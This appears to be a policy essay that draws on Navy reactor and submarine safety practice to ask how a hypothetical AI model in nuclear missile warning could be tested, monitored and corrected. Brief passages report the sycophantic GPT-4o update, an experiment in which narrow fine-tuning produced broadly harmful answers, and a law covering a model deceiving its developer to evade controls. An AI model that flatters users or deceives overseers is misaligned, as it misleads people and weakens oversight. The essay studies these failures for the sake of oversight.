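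Examiners could also test whether officers can predict the model's behaviour, by showing a candidate recorded events and asking what score the model gave each one, or whether its alarm was correct. But with a model as accurate as the invented one, a candidate who always answered that the model was right would be correct on 9,999 of every 10,000 ordinary events. The test would have to concentrate on the model's mistakes, and there would be very few to use. The model raises one false alarm every ten years, so a board would need two centuries to collect 20, and it would have no real examples of a missed attack. Examiners could simulate hard cases, but then they would be testing whether officers can spot the kinds of mistake that the simulation's designers had thought of.

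The board would have the most trouble with the kind of question Rickover cared about most, such as why an event scored high. Reactor examiners know the answers to their questions, since the physics is in textbooks and the engineers who designed the plant can settle disputes. Nobody knows why an opaque model gave a particular score, so the board couldn't mark one officer's explanation right and another's wrong. The model could generate an explanation, but the board couldn't rely on it for marking, since such explanations don't always match what produced the output.

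People work safely with many things they can't explain. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still don't fully know how they work. Anaesthetists manage because they know from millions of operations how patients respond to each dose, and they can watch the patient and adjust it. Similar knowledge could be enough for an officer whose model only filters out routine noise, because each year brings a thousand more examples. It is a poor basis for trusting the model's judgement of an attack, because neither the officer's experience nor the model's training data would include a real one.

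### Can people learn when a model errs?

Experiments suggest that people can learn a model's weak points if those are simple and stable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that people working with a simulated AI partner learned when to overrule it more easily if its errors followed a short rule and happened every time the rule applied. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used a program to find such rules automatically. It searched for groups of cases in which an image-recognition model did unusually well or badly, described each group in plain language, and trained people on examples. The training improved accuracy by about 5 percent when people and the model looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures, but made no clear difference on a question-answering task.

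General instruction in AI seems to help less. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others. Since every doctor had the training, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm from bad advice, but the training didn't prevent that harm.

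In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that people who used ChatGPT on logic problems from a law-school admission test did better than a comparison population but overestimated their scores. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. A course that makes officers comfortable with a system could therefore make them worse at noticing when it fails.

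Explanations have also had mixed results. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People's judgments improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

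In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a language model to help them answer factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

The two aids that worked gave people something to check. A warning officer with enough time could also check a source, such as the radar track behind a summary. But the participants were answering quiz questions, so the size of any effect may be quite different for trained officers under pressure. None of the experiments tested people on mistakes they would meet only once in a career.

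An officer's qualification to use a model would also go out of date quickly. Naval crews requalify every two years on plants that barely change, while a software supplier might retrain a model several times in that period. Even an update that makes the model more accurate can cause new mistakes in cases where officers have learned to trust it, so both the officers and the software would need to be tested again after each update.

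### Losing the skill

Even experts may lose their skill when a machine does part of the work. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. The doctors, all highly experienced, found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

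The study wasn't a randomised trial, and other things changed, including the number of examinations the clinics performed, so part of the fall may have happened because doctors were busier. Still, it measured experienced professionals doing their real work, and the drop appeared within a few months.

Beginners risk never acquiring the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent, with the widest gap on finding faults in code. The assistant didn't make programmers significantly faster. The users who did well on the quiz had mostly asked it to explain ideas instead of having it do the work.

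Duty officers in missile warning could lose skill if a model removed nearly all the harmless launches before anyone saw them. They would see only the rare, confusing cases and have much less experience to help them judge those cases.

Following the Navy's approach, warning crews would practise without the model. They could judge a share of each week's events with it switched off, and an outside board could score them, as the examining board scores reactor crews. Crews could also rehearse for cases in which the model is wrong. Airport security services similarly insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see, which keeps the screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss.

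Running a training drill on a live warning system is dangerous. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack, meant for training, appeared on the real displays at NORAD, and officers spent several minutes establishing that no missiles were coming. Crews would need to drill on a separate copy of the system that runs the same version of the model they use on duty.

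## Reporting and correcting small faults

Training doesn't prevent every mistake, so Naval Reactors also requires crews to report them, even harmless ones. When NASA studied the programme, crews had to report any departure from normal operation by a system, a piece of equipment or a person. Even a problem with training or paperwork could lead to a formal report. Reporting works only if someone notices the fault, finds out why it happened and can tell whether the repair worked, and an opaque model makes each of these steps harder.

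### The wrong fuses

A student at one of the Navy's land-based training reactors was assigned to clean and inspect some fuses but pulled out the wrong ones. The plant briefly lost electrical power, and the reactor shut itself down. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives this as an example of a typical fault in its review of the programme. That review (GAO 1991) is the only outside study of the Navy's reactor reports on this scale.

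The shutdown made this fault obvious. The next step in such a case is a critique, a fact-finding meeting with the people involved, held as soon as somebody identifies a problem. It establishes what happened, how it happened and what to do immediately. Here it would probably cover which fuses the written instructions named, how the fuse panel was labelled and where the instructor was standing. The people running a critique are meant to look for facts, not for somebody to blame.

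The report form sorts causes under four headings: procedures, material, personnel and design. A report can give more than one cause. Pulling the wrong fuse looks like a personnel error, but the report should also list procedures if the instructions were vague, and design if two identical panels sat side by side. For the most significant events, senior managers hold a separate meeting to determine the underlying causes and plan long-term changes.

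The ship or site then proposes how to prevent the problem from happening again, and headquarters engineers review the proposal. In the fuse case, the corrective action was more training for the student. Headquarters also sends the report to other organisations in the programme, so that ships that have never had the problem can take precautions. A report on a training reactor stays open until the contractor has finished the corrective action. Somebody then has to check whether the action worked, which for the fuses would mean finding out whether students were still pulling the wrong ones.

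### What reaches the Director

Naval Reactors sorts faults into a pyramid with three levels, and a reactor accident sits at its tip.

| Level | What the ship or site does | Headquarters' part |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents (top) | The captain or head of the site writes a report that goes directly to the Director | Takes part in every case |
| Near misses (middle) | Managers usually hold a formal review | Takes part in some cases |
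| Deficiencies (bottom) | The crew or site finds the cause and corrects it | Usually sees the case later, when inspectors check how well the site examines its own faults |

The Director can look into a fault at any level. Every captain writes to him, quarterly when the ship is operating and monthly when it is in for maintenance, and his field offices write every two weeks. As with the annual examination, news of a problem can't easily stop at the captain's immediate superior.

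Future captains learn why small faults matter. One instructor talks about megacuries, the quantities of radioactivity in a reactor. Another then talks about picocuries, which are 10^18 times smaller, and how small amounts become unmanageable if crews neglect them. Naval Reactors treats radioactive contamination of a sailor's skin as a significant event, and in the five years to 2003 the fleet had very few cases, orders of magnitude fewer than some civilian programmes. This shows that attention to a small fault can make that fault rarer, but not that fewer skin contaminations mean a lower chance of core damage.

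Inspectors also give sites a reason to look for their own faults. Each site assesses itself before an evaluation, and headquarters criticises the site for any problem its assessment missed. A manager who hides a fault that inspectors then find therefore risks a worse result than one who admits it.

### The 1991 review

A House subcommittee asked GAO to investigate after allegations about radiation, asbestos and unsafe reactors at the programme's laboratories. GAO's staff worked on the review from January 1990 to February 1991. They sent a memorandum to more than 4,000 employees of the Knolls laboratory and its subcontractors, inviting anyone who knew of a problem to contact them outside working hours.

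The nine training reactors had produced more than 12,000 incident reports by July 1990, and GAO read over 1,700 of them. It chose every report since January 1988, every report since 1983 that Naval Reactors had rated slightly more significant than the rest, and all those about particular safety systems or possible risks to the environment. Most described problems such as blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes by trainees. One site filed a report because a worker had entered the reactor space without a pocket radiation meter, even though he was wearing his main meter, which showed no exposure. GAO found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel.

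The nine reactors had run for 247 reactor-years, so the 12,000 reports come to about one per reactor per week. An organisation that wanted to look good wouldn't file so many reports about fuses, so the number is good evidence that reporting trivial faults was routine at these sites, at least for faults that several people could see.

GAO's selection of reports was a sensible way to find the worst events, but it can't be used to estimate how common each kind was. The selection also relied partly on Naval Reactors' own judgement of which reports were significant, so GAO could have missed a serious event that the programme had underrated before 1988, though it is unlikely to have missed a damaged core.

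The bigger limits are in GAO's scope. The reports came from training reactors on land, which seldom ran at full power and where instructors watched students who were expected to make mistakes. Crews at sea have other pressures, and GAO didn't review their reports. It also couldn't count faults that nobody had written up. The memorandum to employees was one way around this, and complaints from former staff are another. GAO (1980) had already examined 17 allegations about leaking valves, asbestos dust and frequent unplanned shutdowns, made by two former instructors at the Windsor training reactor in Connecticut.

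The 1991 review did find one serious lapse. For three months in 1986, sailors working under Knolls' direction removed asbestos at a training site in New York State while asbestos levels in the air exceeded federal limits. A Naval Reactors board blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. Knolls was filing reports about missing pocket meters, but it hadn't taken the same care with asbestos as it did with radiation. It then rebuilt its asbestos controls, modelling them on its radiological ones, and its own assessment six months later found them effective.

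### Do small faults lead to large ones?

The pyramid is a version of one that Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator, published in 1931. He estimated that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious injuries at the top. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the insurance records he used have not survived.

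The best evidence for the idea from reactors is an event at Davis-Besse, an Ohio power station, in September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. As at Three Mile Island, the operators saw the water gauge rise and cut back the emergency water supply. The reactor was at 9 percent power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and recommended new instructions for operators. According to the President's Commission on the accident, the company had not sent them out when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island. A system that passed each site's reports to all the others would have had a good chance of preventing the accident.

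In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore used records from more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more of the less severe injuries were more likely to have a death later.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In March 2005 a tower at BP's Texas City refinery was overfilled with petrol, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former Secretary of State, found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. Slips and cut hands have different causes from an overfilled tower, so a fall in those injuries was not evidence that the tower was safe. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found that in Finnish construction, years with more reported accidents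 tended to have fewer deaths. Fewer reports may mean only that people have stopped reporting accidents.

These findings can be reconciled. A small fault is a useful warning when it could grow into a large one, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse could have, but a count of small faults of every kind is a poor guide to the risk of a serious failure. The Navy's practice is sound to the extent that engineers read each report and ask what the fault could have led to. It would be much weaker if captains or admirals judged ships by the number of reports.

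### USS *Hampton*

The system can't correct a fault that everyone who knows of it wants to hide. In October 2007 the Navy disclosed that sailors on the attack submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped a required daily analysis of the reactor's water for more than a month and made up the records, according to Associated Press' *Nuclear sub crew faked its inspection records* (2007). In March 2008 the Navy released the findings of its full investigation, which showed that crew members had falsified weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006 and that some had cheated on examinations, according to Associated Press' *11 Aboard Navy Sub Disciplined for Fraud, Cheating*.

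The water has to be very pure because the wrong chemistry slowly corrodes the metal it touches. Its radioactivity also matters, since a rise can be an early sign that fuel is leaking. The sailors had therefore faked one of the checks that would warn of the accident the Navy says it has never had. The submarine came back from a seven-month deployment in the Pacific with no damage to the core, as one would expect of a plant with large margins, so the crew had no reason to stop based on the plant's condition.

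Vice Admiral John Donnelly, the commander of the submarine force, said that a chief petty officer on the squadron's staff, who was not part of the crew, noticed irregularities in the records during a routine check. His remarks are reproduced in *USS Hampton* (2007), a post on a submariners' blog. One part of the Navy's system caught another part's failure, but only after months.

Donnelly thought the sailors had been "pushing the easy button" to avoid long hours and hard work. In the report form's terms, that was a personnel problem. The blogger wanted investigators to also ask why a whole division had chosen to dodge this job, and whether the tests could be less frequent or take less time. That would have put procedures on the form too, but he doubted that Naval Reactors would admit that a procedure had been poor.

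The investigators did look beyond the sailors, at least as far as the captain. Rear Admiral Joe Walsh, who commanded submarines in the Pacific, wrote that the captain "set unachievable standards for his crew, was intolerant of failure and publicly berated personnel", and that such lapses had contributed directly to the problems. *The San Diego Union-Tribune* published the censored findings, and a former submarine engineer officer discussed them in a blog post, *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008). One officer, whose name the Navy blacked out, had kept up "an appearance of ignorance" about the violations so that he could deny knowing about them. The Navy disciplined four officers and seven enlisted sailors, and dismissed the captain and the engineer. The blogger thought an investigator could find some of the lesser faults on the best-run boats.

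Walsh's account suggests that fear was partly to blame. A sailor who missed a test could have said so, and the rules would have called for a critique focused on facts. But he also had to face a captain who shouted at people in public. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found something similar in a small study of eight hospital units. The better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them.

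Naval Reactors wants critiques without blame, but it also wants each person to answer personally for safety, and these aims conflict. Rickover held that unless you can point to the man responsible when something goes wrong, nobody ever was responsible. Most captains evidently manage both, but a captain who can't will get clean records and no reports, which can look the same to headquarters as a well-run ship. Donnelly said he had no sign of a problem across the force, though an absence of reports would not have been much reassurance.

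### Finding a wrong score

The hypothetical launch-scoring model scores about 1,000 harmless events a year. Some of its errors would be as obvious as the student's fuses. If it raises an alarm and no missile lands within about half an hour, the alarm was false.

The dangerous error is a missed attack, and nobody would learn of one until it was too late. If a fault made the model rate everything harmless, it would be right about every event until a real attack, which at the invented odds comes once in a thousand years. Its record would improve, because the false alarms would stop. In a reactor, a dead instrument's readings usually conflict with those of working instruments, and operators notice.

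A model can also be right for a bad reason. It might rate a rocket harmless because the rocket came from a site that launches satellites, without using the rocket's path. Those ratings would be correct until somebody fired a missile from that site.

Even engineers with full access to a model can be slow to notice that it has got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that three overlapping faults caused its Claude models to give some users poor answers for several weeks that August and September. The company's own tests didn't detect the decline, partly because the model often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users' complaints revealed the problem. A warning centre's duty officers couldn't provide that signal, because they are a few dozen people who see a handful of difficult cases.

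### Finding a cause

The three causes Anthropic found were a routing error that sent requests to the wrong servers, a misconfigured server, and a bug in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. All three could have been recorded on the Navy's form. Many faults in AI systems occur in the ordinary software and hardware around the model, where the Navy's method would work.

An ordinary fault also caused false alarms in American missile warning. On 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters showed missiles coming from submarines, in numbers that kept changing. NORAD kept the same equipment running to see whether the fault would recur, and three days later it did. Engineers traced it to a failed 46-cent chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent out test messages that gave the number of missiles as zero, and the chip had been replacing some of the zeros with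 twos. The causes were material (a part had failed) and design (the test messages looked like attack messages), and the remedies followed directly from them.

When a learned error leads the model to give a harmless event a high score, no part has failed as the chip did, the officers have followed their procedures, and the software has done the arithmetic correctly. The nearest heading on the Navy's form is "Design", since a badly chosen set of training examples could fairly be called a design fault. But the heading is useful only if engineers can learn from it what to change. They can relabel a fuse panel if they see that it looks like another, but if they know only that the training went wrong somewhere, they have to guess which examples to add, then retrain the model and check the result.

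Interpretability research, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, may eventually narrow this gap. For a small classifier, engineers can already change one input at a time to see which ones affected the score in this event. But they can't tell from this which other events would set off the same response.

### What "corrected" means

Replacing a fuse leaves the rest of the plant unchanged, but retraining a model adjusts many of its weights together, including ones it uses for events it already handled well. Suppose engineers test the launch model on 100,000 simulated harmless events and it raises 10 false alarms. After retraining, it raises 5 on the same events, but 3 of those could be on events that the old version scored correctly. In that case, the engineers have fixed 8 errors and introduced 3. On the Navy's form, each of those 3 would be a new fault caused by the corrective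 action for another.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the large language model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it now flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the update had done well in the company's other tests and OpenAI released it. The Navy's system is designed so that people take such remarks seriously, but they would have had trouble examining this one in a critique, because the testers couldn't point to a particular fault.

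*Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, produced by experiment. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The experiment shows that a narrow change in training can affect behaviour that the people making the change would have no reason to check. The comparison with a warning model is limited, because nobody would correct one with deliberately bad examples, and a small classifier has much less unrelated behaviour to disturb.

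So the Navy's last step, checking that the fix worked, becomes a test of the whole model. Testing only the event that went wrong isn't enough, because engineers can nearly always train a model to get one known event right. By the rule of three that applies to the reactor record, they would need 30,000 harmless events without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the new version's false alarm rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. The sensors take 30 years to supply that many. Old recordings would help if the engineers had kept them out of the training data, since a model does better on examples it has already seen. But each time they retrain because of a failure on the reserved recordings, those recordings become part of the training too.

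### Sharing reports between organisations

When one ship reports a fault, the others get a warning before they make the same mistake. Copies of an AI model are identical, so every command using the same version would already have the fault. Two warning centres that received the same data could fail at the same moment. But a correction can reach all the commands in a day, whereas a shipyard has to modify submarines one at a time.

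Reporting between AI companies and governments is at an early stage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it defines as critical involve death or injury. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In the Navy's terms, the law covers the tip of the pyramid, and a wrong score that an officer caught in time would fall far below its threshold.

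*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries for lessons that could apply to AI. The choices it discusses include whether to collect near misses, whether to make reporting compulsory and whether to let reporters stay anonymous. Aviation has a system that suits a case like *Hampton*. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The Navy could offer warning officers something similar, but it would do less about the model's own errors, because nobody would know there was anything to report.

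### Recording disagreements

Commands can still collect a model's small faults by looking for disagreement instead of relying on knowing the truth. A warning centre could record every event for which the model, the duty officer and a sensor that doesn't feed the model gave different results. If that happened with 1 event in 100, there would be ten cases a year, few enough for a proper critique of each. Staff could often determine which result was right within days, from the missile's track or another country's announcement of a space launch.

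Staff could also study near misses, in a sense the Navy would recognise. A harmless event that scored just under the alarm threshold was nearly a false alarm, and staff could investigate a rise in such events well before a false alarm occurred. They could also run a new version of the system alongside the old one for some months, without showing its scores to anybody on watch, and study each event on which the two versions differed.

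To allow a replay, the record would need to include the raw sensor data, the exact version and settings of the model, the score, what the screen showed and what the officer did. For some systems this still isn't enough. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, put one question to a language model 1,000 times, on settings that should always give the same answer, and got 80 different ones. The main reason was that the server groups requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes the arithmetic. They rewrote parts of the software and then got 1,000 identical answers, though the software ran more slowly. A command could require this repeatability when it buys a system, and engineers would need it when trying to reproduce a fault, as NORAD did in 1980.

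If commanders use the record of disagreements with the model to evaluate officers, an officer who wrongly overrules the model has a mistake on file, but one who accepts a wrong score can blame the machine. Officers would learn to agree with the model, and disagreements would disappear from the record even if the model had not improved. *Hampton* is a reason to give the record to a staff outside the watch officers' chain of command, and to have that staff ask questions when a centre reports no disagreements.

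Disagreement among the model, the sensor and the officer also can't reveal an error that all three make. Only tests with realistic simulated attacks could expose such an error.

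## Technical authority and certification by evidence

Reports and tests are useful only if somebody has the power to act on them. The Navy calls this power technical authority. The person or office that holds it sets technical requirements and alone may approve a departure from them. Naval Reactors puts one director in charge of all reactor requirements. SUBSAFE, which covers the hull and seawater systems, divides the power among three offices, any of which can hold up a submarine's certification.

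### One director for eight years

President Reagan's Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982) makes one person head of the reactor programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. That person must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and serves an eight-year term that neither department can cut short without the other's agreement. In December 2025, Congress restated in the U.S. Code section *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) that the order stays in force until a law changes it.

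Most senior officers change jobs every two or three years, but a director who serves eight will often still be there when a shortcut goes wrong. His office is responsible for a reactor from design to disposal, so it can't leave the problem to somebody else. NASA found that his engineers also treat their analyses and requirements as their own responsibility for the rest of their careers. They write "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for technical decisions so that later engineers understand a decision before undoing it.

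In 2003 the main contractors earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, and this arrangement seems to have lasted. ExchangeMonitor's *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab work* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government added $1.03 billion to the laboratory contract on the same cost-plus-fixed-fee basis. This doesn't prove that there are still no bonuses, because a contract can combine several kinds of payment.

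In 2003 different companies ran the two design laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, and each laboratory reviewed the other's designs. One company now runs both, according to the Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion* reported that the company won the work from Bechtel in 2018, in a competition for contracts worth about $30 billion over ten years. The laboratories can still check each other's calculations, but the check is somewhat less independent because their managers now answer to the same company.

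### How a change gets approved

Suppose engineers at a laboratory want to replace a type of valve in a reactor's cooling system. They write a recommendation without first getting headquarters' agreement, so that headquarters receives the laboratory's own opinion. If a colleague disagrees, the recommendation must describe the objection and explain why the laboratory rejected it. An objection about reactor safety must also go to the head of the laboratory.

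One engineer at headquarters is responsible for the reply. After asking other specialists for comments, he writes the letter he thinks headquarters should send and circulates it to people who must concur and others who only receive a copy. For a valve, those who must concur would probably include the engineers for valves, the fluid system and materials, and the project officer for the ship. Anybody who receives a copy can ask the author to add more people. The director gets his own copy, on pink paper, and can put the letter on hold.

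Each reviewer must be satisfied that the change is sound in his own field and suitable overall. If he and the author can't agree, and their section heads can't settle it, whoever objects writes a dissent. The director then discusses the proposal and the dissent with them, and either orders more analysis or decides. If the letter has changed substantially, the author must go back to the people who already concurred. Changes that affect operators also go to a section that includes sailors on shore duty from the fleet, and crews may try out a new procedure under controlled conditions before general use.

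All of this happens in writing, and headquarters doesn't allow official actions by email. Rickover thought writing exposed weak arguments that people missed in conversation. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable making an important decision if he heard no differing opinions.

The reactor safety section takes part in decisions as an equal and has no veto. Naval Reactors wants every engineer to stay responsible for safety, which would be harder if a separate office had the final say. The danger is that a director under pressure could overrule everyone. NASA's account doesn't include how often dissents succeed, so it is better evidence of the intended process than of actual practice.

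NASA noticed that its Space Shuttle programme was organised more like Naval Reactors than like SUBSAFE, because the Shuttle programme and Naval Reactors each resolved technical disputes within a single chain of command. But NASA lost two Shuttles and their crews, so concentrated authority evidently isn't enough to ensure safety. The Shuttle's programme manager could waive a technical requirement to save money or time. NASA also often wrote requirements as goals that it knew some parts wouldn't meet, whereas Naval Reactors set requirements that it expected every plant to meet.

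### The loss of *Thresher*

The Navy created SUBSAFE two months after it lost USS *Thresher* on 10 April 1963, during a deep test dive that followed nine months in a shipyard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003), then the admiral responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave a House committee the Navy's account. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. The shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work didn't delay the ship, and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. If the sample was random, the total could have been anywhere from about 250 to 590, but the schedule limited the testing, so the sample probably wasn't random.

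The Navy had evidence of a serious problem with silver-brazed pipe joints before *Thresher* sailed, yet most of her joints had not been tested. Rickover had already had all the silver-brazed joints in the reactor plant, which he controlled, replaced with welded ones. He did this because six joints on submarines had recently failed after passing pressure tests, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2023). The reactor plant and the rest of the submarine therefore had different standards for their pipes, because two different authorities set them.

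Rickover's authority also had a drawback. When *Thresher*'s reactor shut down, the submarine's procedures required the crew to cut off steam to the engines, although the heat left in the plant could have driven it towards the surface for a few minutes. He had approved the use of that heat on the first missile submarine, *George Washington*, but not on *Thresher*'s much deeper-diving class. The Navy later approved it for all its nuclear submarines. The released records contain no explanation for the delay.

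A lawsuit led the Navy to begin releasing those records in September 2020, and they now run to more than 4,000 pages. The Navy's court of inquiry had concluded in 1963 that the loss probably began with flooding through a hole two to five inches across. A volunteer team that has studied the records doubts this conclusion. The crew of *Thresher*'s escort ship heard her blowing air into her tanks and heard her hull collapse, but didn't hear major flooding. Bruce Rule, the acoustic analyst who briefed the court, says his chart of her last 20 minutes didn't show major flooding either. That chart is missing, and he says the one the Navy released in its place is not the one he used.

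The team thinks small leaks, and a failure to pump out enough water, made *Thresher* about 20,000 pounds too heavy. Her reactor's coolant pumps, running at a fast and less reliable speed, then stopped and the reactor shut down. The team blames the loss mainly on the Navy's failure to appreciate the danger of nearly doubling its submarines' operating depth, from 700 feet to 1,300. Computer studies of how her class could recover from that depth, finished only after she sank, showed that her system for blowing water out of the tanks was too weak.

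This is one team's reading of an incomplete record, and nobody can settle the question without the missing chart. If the team is right, SUBSAFE started from a mistaken idea of the immediate cause, but it would still have addressed much of what went wrong. It covers the air system as well as the pipes, and *Thresher*'s sister ship had strainers in her air system that weren't in the design. SUBSAFE probably wouldn't have changed the speed of the pumps or the restart procedure, which were matters for Naval Reactors. The Navy doesn't claim to know the exact cause either. Sullivan told the committee that the specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures had all been deficient. He said the Navy thinks a joint failed and flooded the engine room, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air that should have blown the water out of the tanks.

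### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE is meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" against flooding, while other programmes cover fires, weapons and reactors. Its rules apply only to the structures, systems and components that keep water out or help the submarine recover if it gets in, which include seawater pipes but not bunks. Books for each submarine define this boundary, which lets the Navy apply very strict rules without applying them to everything.

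Inside the boundary, certification depends on objective quality evidence, which means recorded facts showing that a part or a job meets its requirement. For a weld, this includes a form describing the work, the results of a test that doesn't damage the metal, and the worker's signature certifying that he followed the requirements. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If they're missing, Sullivan said, the Navy can't certify the work, no matter how good it is or who did it.

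Later repairs could undo the certification, so SUBSAFE also has re-entry control. Before workers open anything inside the boundary, a document must identify the job and the standard it has to meet. The people who authorise, do and test the job all sign, and the evidence from the new work goes into the submarine's records. A separate programme schedules inspections of parts that may wear out or corrode even if nobody touches them.

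The Navy audits submarines and the organisations that work on them. Before sea trials, auditors examine a planned sample of a submarine's records and installed equipment. At other times, they visit shipyards, contractors, the fleet and the Navy's own headquarters to check whether their procedures can produce work that meets the requirements.

Three offices in Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's organisation for building and maintaining ships, share the decision:

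- The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, and for complying with SUBSAFE.
- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to accept a part that doesn't meet one.
- The submarine safety office runs the audits and checks compliance.

When a submarine is ready, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the process until a problem is resolved. The Navy certifies the submarine once for sea trials and again, after the trials, for unrestricted operations. A programme manager who is behind schedule can request an exception but can't approve it. NASA (2002) identified the separation of compliance checks from programme management as one of SUBSAFE's main strengths.

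### Complacency and false records

The system still decayed. In 1984, when no certified submarine had been lost in more than 20 years, the Navy ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE. Audits found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and several certified components failed. Senior engineers then reviewed the submarine facilities, and their work became more urgent after the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986. They found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals, a habit that NASA's team later saw in the Shuttle programme too.

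The Navy had set up the separate safety office in September 1985, during these reviews, so the independence that NASA admired in 2002 was partly a fix for earlier decay. It is encouraging that the Navy found the decay before it lost a submarine, but the reviews also show that a clean record can weaken the practices that produced it. In 2003, Sullivan warned Congress that staff cuts might soon leave the Navy without enough engineers to support and check submarine work.

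Evidence can also be false. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel for submarine hulls, faked the results of strength and toughness tests from 1985 to 2017. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that the false results covered at least 240 batches of steel. The records looked right, so audits at the time didn't expose the fraud. A colleague in the laboratory eventually noticed altered test cards. No submarine sank, probably because hulls have large safety margins and much of the steel was good. The Navy still had to check the affected boats. Auditors can catch this kind of fraud more easily by repeating a sample of the tests than by reading the records.

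### Who could hold authority over a vendor's model?

The hypothetical launch-scoring model has no obvious single overseer like the director of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. Several commands already share the work of nuclear warning, and a contractor would probably build the model, so no one office would control everything from its training data to its retirement.

Congress could create an office with technical authority over AI in nuclear warning and command. Its contracts could require the vendor to hand over the weights, training data and test records, and forbid changes without approval. The office would also need enough engineers to judge what the vendor told it. In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 300 engineers at headquarters, backed by some 5,500 people in laboratories that worked only for it. A government laboratory could learn enough to judge a small model that classifies satellite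 data, or could build the model itself. But only a few companies can build the best large language models, and their staff will know far more about those models than any government office.

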